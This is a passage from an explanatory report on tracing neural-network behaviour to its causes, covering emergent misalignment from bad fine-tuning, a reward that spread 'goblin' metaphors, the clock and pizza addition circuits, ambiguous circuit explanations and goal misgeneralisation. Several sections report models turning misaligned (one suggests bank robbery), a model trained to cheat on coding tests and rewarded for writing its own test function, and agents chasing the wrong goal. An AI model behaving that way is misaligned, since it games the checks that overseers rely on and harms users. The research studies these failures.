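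Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that insecure code is not the only training data that can cause emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Then they fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on the answers and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Reinforcement learning produced the same effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the reward favoured wrong answers.

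To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of 2.1 million. It resembles the stand-in behind attribution graphs, but it re-expresses the activations at one point in the model instead of imitating a layer of neurons. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data, the text used in the long first phase of next-word prediction. They then kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad fine-tuning.

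They then steered the model with each of these features, adding the feature's direction to the activations to imitate its presence. Ten features produced the most misconduct without making the answers incoherent. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text and to prompts that ask the model to play an unrestrained character. Several of the others concern sarcasm and satire.

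| Test of the toxic persona feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Add it to the original GPT-4o | The model becomes misaligned |
| Subtract it from misaligned copies | Misalignment falls |
| Compare its activity across the fine-tuned copies | It separates every misaligned copy from every aligned one |
| Fine-tune with only 5% bad answers | Its activity rises while the misalignment score is still 0% |

The last result may be the most useful to an engineer. Misconduct appeared in the team's tests only when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad, so the feature gave earlier warning than the behaviour did. The feature also rose in a model that the team had trained to cheat on coding problems, even though that model scored 0% on the main test. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 samples of secure code was enough to bring its misalignment score down to 0.1%.

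Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that combines a feature, the objective and the data. During pre-training, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. When fine-tuning rewards bad advice, strengthening a villain feature lowers the loss, because villains give bad advice. The model then takes on the villain's other behaviour too, including behaviour that nobody trained.

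The fine-tuning data clearly cause the misconduct, since fine-tuning on correct answers about the same subjects doesn't. Steering in both directions is strong evidence that the feature contributes to it. Steering also works on the original GPT-4o, so the feature existed before the bad fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds to this evidence by finding the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing interventions on them with random controls of the same size. It is much less certain that the feature originated in villainous text. That interpretation rests on the texts that activate the feature most, which came from public collections instead of GPT-4o's own training data.

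In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to fill that gap with four open models of 7 billion to 27 billion weights. They found similar features, and steering the strongest one in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad fine-tuning. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

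If such documents had taught the models these personas, more of the same might bring the personas out. So the team turned the documents into answers to suitable questions and fine-tuned the models on them. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers on the same themes. These are results for Gemma 3 27B at one setting:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
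|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents about villains and domination | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic answers based on those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic answers based on random documents | 4.0% | comparable to the row above |

The human-written text mostly made the model incoherent. The synthetic answers worked better, especially when they drew on the villain documents rather than random ones, so the subject contributes to the effect but isn't enough to produce it. Vetter and colleagues can't say whether the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text explains the difference. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one, in which case a few clear pointers to that persona would have more effect than many stories.

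The team also acknowledges that the ranking doesn't show which documents created the feature, since a document can activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it. The developers of the four models have not published their pre-training data, so the team used the million documents as a substitute. Adding or removing such documents during pre-training would test the link directly, but the team couldn't afford to do that. So far, the team has traced the misconduct through the persona feature to the fine-tuning data, but not to the original pre-training text.

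### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI traced a strange habit in its models to a cause without analyzing any circuits. Around GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this alarming at first, but it began an investigation after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

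One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", came with instructions to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The first clue came from usage records, in which Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word nearly 80 times as often, on average, as other responses. The habit was clearly concentrated in Nerdy, but the instructions could explain it only partly, since it had been growing from one model to the next.

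The team then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Because the comparison was within the same task, the result can't be explained by some tasks simply attracting both goblins and high scores. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a reward unrelated to goblins would score them higher in about half the datasets by chance. OpenAI also doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were.

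The outputs were as important as the scores. In one experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a small model earns 3 points either for code that passes the real tests or for writing its own test function that runs without an error. The scores alone would not distinguish an honest solution from a trick. OpenAI could find the goblins because it had kept the model's outputs along with their scores.

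The reward applied only when the model was acting as Nerdy, yet the model also mentioned goblins when it wasn't. The team tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. They inferred that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. They also describe a likely feedback loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some playful outputs contain goblins, and developers reuse model outputs as fine-tuning data, so the next model learns the word. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

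Those examples show that the loop was possible, but not how much it contributed. Two curves rising together are also weaker evidence than a training run without the reward, and OpenAI reports no such run. It has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Both changes are sensible engineering, but if a later model does not mention goblins, it would be unclear which change had worked.

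Even so, the investigation came closer to a rationale than circuit analysis could have. An analyst with access to the weights might have found a goblin feature and shown that suppressing it removes the word, but only the records led to the reward for nerdiness. Unlike a circuit, the reward was chosen by people for a purpose. They wanted a playful assistant and measured playfulness with a score, which goblins happened to raise. In Wright's sense, the goblins were there because they raised the score, although nobody intended them.

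### What outsiders could find

GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigation found the reward, and OpenAI employees noticed that it often mentioned goblins when they tested it in Codex. The company therefore added an instruction telling Codex never to mention goblins and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This instruction was the first sign of a cause visible outside the company, and it puzzled the people who found it. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the public interest seems to have prompted OpenAI to explain.

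Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* describes what outsiders knew before the explanation. They had the text of the instruction, complaints from users, and a finding from LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous models, that GPT-5.5 used such words more often even without any instruction about them. This was enough to establish that the habit came from the model and not from a particular app, but the reason for the ban remained unclear.

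An outside assessor could have counted goblins in the model's answers and, while the Nerdy personality was still on offer, noticed that it produced far more of them than other personalities did. To trace the habit to its training, they would have needed to know which reward signals OpenAI used and what each was for. They would also have needed the scored outputs, the word counts from training checkpoints, and the fine-tuning data, with a note of which examples an earlier model had written. All of these records were inside the company, and publishing the model's weights would not have replaced them.

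The instruction in Codex had no stated reason until 29 April 2026. Before then, readers could see exactly what it did but could not judge whether it was still needed. With the reason on record, a maintainer knows that the instruction compensates for a fault in GPT-5.5's training and can reconsider it when a model trained without that reward replaces GPT-5.5.

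## Alternatives not adopted and rival explanations

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward that people had designed, so an assessor could ask those people which other rewards they had considered. Training leaves no similar list of rejected circuits, because the training program never compares two finished circuits. The best available substitute is to find out what else training could have produced.

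An alternative to a circuit can be either a different mechanism or a different description of the same mechanism. Two networks may both add correctly but in different ways, and then each network's circuit is an alternative to the other's. One network may also fit two different descriptions, and then the analyst has rival explanations of a single circuit. An analyst who confuses these cases might record another reading of the same weights as a rejected design.

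### The clock and the pizza

Researchers call addition by rotation the "clock" algorithm because it works like a clock face, where three hours after 10 is 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks seem to add differently. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, in which every head always takes in both numbers equally. The clock algorithm needs to multiply the two inputs, but constant attention can only add them. Both kinds of network still placed the numbers around circles and got every answer right.

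The network with constant attention works with the midpoint between the two points. If $\mathbf{E}_a$ is the point for the number $a$, the midpoint is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The part in brackets depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for the different sums divide the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the "pizza" algorithm. Finding the right line takes only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. The score for a candidate answer $c$ is then

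$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The clock's score is the second factor alone. The first factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, where the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. In the example with p = 7, four pairs of numbers add up to 1. A clock circuit gives the right answer a score of 1 for each of these pairs at every frequency. An ideal pizza circuit gives these scores:

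| Pair | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 + 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.75 |
| 3 + 5 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| 2 + 6 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.75 |

Each frequency has its own weak pair, and the other frequencies make up for it. Zhong and colleagues saw the same effect in a trained network. Its accuracy fell to 32.8% when they kept only one of its circles and was 91.4% when they kept three. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles.

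Zhong and colleagues also used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no dependence. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. When they trained networks with settings in between, they found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks may combine the two algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. The rest used other arrangements, such as lines and looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

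This comes close to an entry in a design rationale. The pizza algorithm is the rejected alternative, and networks whose attention could multiply learned another algorithm instead. But the engineer who chose ordinary attention need not have known about either algorithm.

### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded two networks, one that Zhong and colleagues had classed as a clock and one as a pizza, and looked at the signals entering the neurons. In a clock, these signals should lie on a circle, but in both networks they lay on a flat disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

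Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. For both kinds of attention, the two numbers were usually equal or nearly equal, and the two distributions were almost identical. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. Their finding also casts some doubt on Nanda and colleagues' account of their own network, in which attention heads do part of the multiplying, though Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not examine that network.

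The evidence about what enters the neurons is strong. But Zhong and colleagues mainly measured the network's output scores, which depended on distance much more in one case than in the other. The same first step could lead to different later steps, and Zhong and colleagues explained the neurons in between least. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they checked this layer by listing its outputs for every input, without working out how it produces them.

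*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats the clock and the pizza as two implementations of one abstract algorithm. On this view, whether the pizza counts as an alternative depends on how finely the analyst describes the algorithm. For safety purposes, it seems reasonable to count two circuits as different if they would fail on different inputs. The clock and the pizza differ by that rule, because a damaged pizza circuit would first go wrong on pairs of numbers that are far apart on its circles, while a damaged clock would have no such weakness.

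### Why one frequency wins

Both algorithms need frequencies, and for a prime modulus every frequency works equally well, so the task cannot explain why a network uses frequency 14 rather than 15. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the random starting weights determine the frequency of a single neuron.

Any list of random weights is a mixture of all the possible frequencies. For each frequency, a neuron therefore starts with a faint wave in its input weights, with starting angle $\phi$, and another in its output weights, with starting angle $\psi$. The two waves work together best when the second angle is twice the first, so what matters is the misalignment

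$$D = 2\phi - \psi$$

Early in training, the waves grow at a rate that depends on $\cos D$ and turn towards alignment at a speed that depends on $\sin D$. A frequency with no misalignment ($D = 0$) grows at full speed from the beginning, while one that is 90° out has to turn before it can grow. Growth speeds up as the waves get larger, so the frequency that starts large and well aligned outgrows the others until it is the only one left in the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. Their proof covers neurons that square their input and start with very small weights.

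The mechanism explains why a neuron has its frequency, but in a wide network it does not determine which frequencies the whole network uses. He et al. trained a network of 512 neurons with p = 23, which allows only 11 frequencies, and each frequency was learned by some of the neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found that the frequencies were spread evenly across the neurons.

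The random start matters more for networks like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, which use only a handful of frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* found that adding a second layer, or letting the network learn its own table of inputs, is enough to make it use a handful of frequencies instead of all of them, but does not explain why. In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026), six networks trained with p = 113 from different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) differed in their five strongest frequencies, but a geometric property of their representations recurred across runs. The paper also warns that two networks with the same frequency may not have learned the same thing.

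The order of the training examples, like the starting weights, can accidentally influence which frequencies a network uses. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) studied addition modulo 9,973 and varied this order. When the order followed steps of 99, the 14 strongest frequencies were all predictable from that step. A fixed random order led to other frequencies, which reflected patterns in that particular order. Engineers can also influence the frequencies on purpose. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), changing the rule for updating the weights produced networks that relied on more frequencies.

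### Retraining as a substitute for a list

These studies suggest that a developer could keep the data, architecture and training objective fixed, train many copies of the network from different seeds, and count how often each circuit appears. The developer could then compare the circuits by accuracy, margin, or robustness to unfamiliar inputs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures for the same task and loss, so an analyst who studies a single run may draw overly specific conclusions about how networks solve the task.

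Clocks and pizzas can both be perfectly accurate, so accuracy often cannot distinguish the solutions, but margin can. In the example with p = 7, if the waves again have a total amplitude of 1, split equally among the three frequencies, the clock has a margin of 1.17 and the pizza 0.51. Robustness probably matters most for safety. Retrained copies may handle new data differently, as Saphra's text classifiers in The Gradient did, and a developer would want to know which kind a product contains.

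However, a better score does not explain why a network has its circuit. Networks with constant attention use the pizza algorithm despite its smaller margin, because their attention cannot multiply inputs.

Retraining also finds only the solutions that training tends to reach. A lookup table is another way to do modular addition, which a human designer would probably have considered and rejected as too large. But a developer could retrain the network many times without ever seeing one.

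The biggest obstacle is the amount of computation that repeated training runs require. If one run in 20 produces a dangerous circuit, the chance of missing it in $n$ runs is $0.95^n$, so a developer needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This is easy for a network that adds two numbers, but a single run of a frontier model needs a large computing cluster, and its developer cannot repeat that run 59 times. Sorting the results would be just as hard, because each attribution graph covers only one prompt.

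Developers could instead retrain small copies or repeat only the fine-tuning. But fine-tuning runs all start from the same pre-trained model, so they give little evidence about the circuits that pre-training could have produced. In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, changing the width alone could make a network learn the pizza algorithm instead of the clock algorithm, so a small copy of a language model might learn a circuit that the large one would not.

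### Many explanations of one small network

Retraining shows how networks differ, but not which description of a single trained network is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations in mechanistic interpretability are identifiable. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three neurons, small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

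The study tested two strategies that researchers use. In the circuit-first strategy, the researcher looks for a part of the network that produces the behaviour and then interprets it. A circuit counts as perfect if it still gives the right answers when the researcher removes everything else. The interpretation assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in the circuit. The interpretation is valid if the gates match the neurons' activations and follow from one another layer by layer.

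In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers write down a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate results. They test a match by replacing those neurons' activity with the activity a different input would produce. The match is perfect if the network's output always changes exactly as the algorithm predicts.

The circuit-first strategy produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. For the algorithm-first strategy, the team tried only two algorithms. Both matched perfectly, and the team found 159 ways to map them onto the neurons.

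To see how such ambiguity arises, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. An analyst who reads the neuron as a logic gate must choose which activations count as "on". The neuron computes OR if everything above 0.25 counts, and AND if only values above 0.75 count. XOR also allows several algorithms, such as "at least one input but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

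The problem got worse as the team increased the width of the two layers from two to five neurons. The median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm-first matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ only in a superfluous connection count separately, and so do two copies of one algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the noise that the team added, so a circuit can pass easily. Still, two different algorithms passed the strictest test in the same network. An engineer documenting the network's algorithm would have had to choose between them without evidence.

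### Replies to the XOR result

One reply is that the criteria are too lenient. Méloux and colleagues found that tightening them by preferring the smallest circuit still did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a different account. They see more promise in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model counts as a faithful summary of a complicated one. It requires an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts this as a necessary condition but notes that it gives only a yes or a no, so explanations that are partly right are hard to judge.

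*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit the same behaviour. The evidence may be too weak to separate them, in which case researchers can restrict what counts as an explanation. Or the network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, in which case researchers need more targeted interventions. Two explanations can then both be true, and an engineer should record both, because if one pathway is disabled to remove an unwanted behaviour, the other might keep it going. The paper's title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, and the paper recommends a similar control for networks, running the same analysis on one with random weights.

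Another reply is that richer tasks leave less room for ambiguity, but the evidence is mixed. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few small layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. The modular-addition circuit has passed much harder tests than the XOR circuits, yet researchers still disagree about whether networks of that kind use the clock algorithm.

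The most permissive position is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts well, which is sensible when they agree on every input. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise values explanations for the prediction and control they allow. But two explanations of a network may agree on every tested input and differ on others, and a safety engineer is often most interested in the inputs where they differ.

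Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured what this disagreement could mean for an audit. He used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and a well-known test in which the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". He ran the circuit search under 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published tools, and turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. If two auditors had each picked one of these at random, their statements would have differed 73.2% of the time. Of the two most common statements, one attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers and the other to its late layers.

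Mahale's 73.2% depends heavily on his choice of settings, since one scoring method accounts for about half of the circuits that survived. When he compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the circuits contain some information, but not enough for two auditors to reliably reach the same conclusion. Mahale studied one model and one task, and he does not claim the result holds for larger models.

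The features found can also depend on the random seed of the tool used to find them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. With 512 features, 91.8% had a match in the other copy, but with 32,768 features only 54.5% did. An analyst who reports a circuit built from such features should therefore check that it still appears after changing the autoencoder's seed as well as the network's.

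### An entry with no decision behind it

An analyst who had done all this work for a modular-addition network could write a long entry under "rejected alternatives", listing the pizza algorithm, the lookup table and the other sets of frequencies, with their margins and how often each appeared in retrained copies. For Ariane 5, the equivalent entry would have been that the project left three conversions unguarded because of the limit on processor workload, a decision that a later engineer with a faster processor could have reopened. The modular-addition network uses frequency 14 rather than 15 because of random numbers. Nobody weighed one against the other, so nobody is answerable for the choice, and there is no reason behind it that could turn out to be mistaken or out of date.

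A developer can turn the comparison into a decision by acting on it. Suppose a company trains 20 small copies of the contract model. In 14 of them a circuit copies the old price, and in the other six a circuit looks for a later correction. If the company releases one of the six for that reason, it has chosen between alternatives for a reason that an assessor can question. But the company chose between finished networks, so if the assessor asked why those six had the better circuit, it could only provide the list of random seeds.

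## Unrecorded assumptions in training data and in circuit explanations

The company that released one of the six better contract models would still have to find out when its circuit works. Suppose that in every training contract with a corrected price, the correction appears below the old price. A circuit that looks for a later correction handles all of these contracts correctly but fails when a contract puts the corrected price at the top. An engineer who programmed the rule by hand could have noted beside it that the correction must come after the old price. The developers of a trained network may not know about this condition, because every contract they had met it.

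### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known demonstration of this uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train programs, called agents, to play it. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

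This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but seems to pursue a different goal from the intended one. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by reaching coins. But going right and going to the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour either one.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, a second network that estimates how much reward the agent can still expect and guides its training. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the same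 regularity in the levels had led the critic to depend on the coin being at the wall and the agent to depend on it being to the right.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, far fewer agents ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agents stopped relying on its location.

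Later work has confirmed the failure and looked for ways to prevent it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, hardly more than the 55.50% of a baseline agent. An agent trained by a different method did aim for the coin after practising, without rewards, in levels where the coin was elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents to minimise their largest regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that runs to the end has no regret in levels where the coin is there, so this method can help only if the training program can also generate levels with the coin elsewhere. These remedies all require someone to have realised that the coin's position could vary.

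### Looking for the condition inside the network

Ordinary testing often misses a network's unrecorded assumptions because test data tend to share the regularities of the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. Searching the training data for regularities isn't enough either, because a network may rely on only some of them. *UNMASK* (2026) notes this limit, though it treats any property that changes the odds of a label as a potential shortcut. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five regularities in training sets and found four cases in which a classifier had learned a shortcut. Their method, which does not look inside the classifier, clearly identified three. In the fourth, it reported "a continuous sound" when the planted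 cue was wind.

In principle, a complete circuit would reveal an unrecorded assumption before it caused a failure. If researchers understood a CoinRun agent as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues understood a network trained on modular addition, they could see, without moving the coin, that it has almost no influence on the agent's movements. Researchers don't have complete circuits for larger networks, and partial methods have had mixed results.

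Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using two extra language models. One turns Claude's activations into a written description, and the other turns the description back into activations. Both are trained to make the reconstructed activations close to the originals. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude was representing the user as a native Russian speaker, based on slight and misleading cues. This led them to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

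The team found the cause only after the failure, because they needed the odd answers to know which activations to examine. The descriptions also contain some false claims, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. The training examples are therefore much better evidence than the descriptions that led the team to them.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a shortcut that is harder to detect by examining the network. Researchers added a red patch to training photographs of sheep, and the network learned to recognise sheep by the patch. It then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM, a common technique that uses a network's activations to highlight the parts of a picture that led to its answer, can't highlight a patch that isn't in the picture. The researchers concluded that finding such a shortcut requires examining the training data, and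 their method traced the mistake to the patch in a training photograph. Grad-CAM is cruder than circuit analysis, but attribution graphs have a similar limitation because they show only the features active on one prompt.

Researchers sometimes find a suspicious component but cannot show that it matters. Hospitals often stamp text in the corners of X-rays, and a classifier may learn to rely on this text instead of the lungs. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched the 144 attention heads of an image network and found one that attended mainly to the corner in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. Painting over the text with realistic tissue raised the head's attention to the lungs by about half on those X-rays and hardly changed it on the others. Removing the head from a similar network fine-tuned to diagnose chest conditions changed 5% of the diagnoses,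 but the X-rays on which the head attended mainly to the corner were no more affected than the rest. Removing two more heads as well changed 10%, again with no difference between the groups.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same signal, and that testing the outputs cannot detect the circuit. Their results are equally consistent with a classifier that does not use the text for diagnosis. They first found the head in a network trained on general photographs, so it may just respond to sharp contrast in corners. Painting over the text and comparing the diagnoses would be a more direct test.

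Many tools also detect only what the analyst expects. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, try to avoid this by labelling every neuron automatically. They use an image-and-text model to compare the pictures that activate each neuron most with written concepts, then sort the neurons into valid, spurious and unexpected. They report that this uncovers components tied to spurious correlations. It would probably help less with CoinRun, where a neuron that responds to walls is valid and the fault was that the critic connected walls with reward. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods, and notes that sparse autoencoders often fail on unfamiliar data.

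### Circuits that change with the examples

An explanation of a network also holds only under certain conditions. To find a circuit in a language model, researchers typically choose a set of prompts and make an altered version of each. For every connection in the network, they measure how much the answer changes when that connection carries the signal from the altered prompt. They then keep the connections with the largest average effect across all the prompts. A different set of prompts might have produced a different circuit.

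Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary when the search for them is repeated on changed prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights, on three simple language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. They calculated the overlap between circuits, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so two circuits of ten connections that share five have an overlap of 0.33. They also measured the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

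| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same set | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The search settings also matter, as Mahale found with GPT-2 small. In one Llama model, two circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.086 after changes to how the search averaged its measurements and what it substituted for the original signal. Some of this disagreement is between poor circuits, since in two of the three tasks that model's circuits gave a different answer from the model on roughly 70% of prompts or more. But better software alone won't remove the variation, because even when the team calculated each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size.

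The fairly small effects of paraphrasing in the table don't cover verb agreement, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase those prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) did vary the wording in that task, in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for differently worded prompts fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They developed a more stable search method that reduced the variation from resampling, but it can't remove the variation from rewording, because the model itself uses different circuits for different wordings. A task can be worded in unlimited ways, so Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers all of them.

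Using more examples helps with the part of the problem caused by sampling. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in image networks become steadily more stable as the set of images grows.

### A guarantee against small changes

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee that a circuit will survive a limited number of additions, deletions or replacements among its examples.

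The method works with any existing circuit search method. It deletes each example with probability $p$, searches for a circuit using the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs include it, and as outside the circuit if more than $\tau$ exclude it. Otherwise, it abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit.

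For images, the researchers used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. Suppose someone replaces one crocodile photograph in the set. In 60% of runs the method would have deleted that photograph anyway, so those runs come out the same as before. Only the other 40% can differ. A component that more than 95% of the runs included must therefore still appear in more than 55%, which is a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of the runs are sure to match, and support could fall to 31%. The guarantee therefore covers one change. In general, the number of changes it covers is

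$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Anani and colleagues add a statistical correction for the limited number of runs, which gives the result 99.9% confidence.

The paper states that the certified circuit as a whole stays the same, but its proof shows only that the circuit's components keep majority support. If a component's support falls from 96% to 60%, it still has a majority but no longer passes the 95% threshold, so the method would leave it out of the new circuit.

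The researchers then switched off everything outside a circuit and measured how often the circuit alone gave the right answer. The percentages in brackets are the share of the network's components or connections that are in the circuit.

| Test | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 0.78 | 0.83 (70%) | 0.95 (34%) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 0.20 | 0.73 (40%) | 0.93 (27%) |
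| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 (40%) | 0.94 (34%) |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 1.00 | 1.00 (30%) | 1.00 (13%) |
| Choosing a later year | 1.00 | 1.00 (4%) | 1.00 (1%) |

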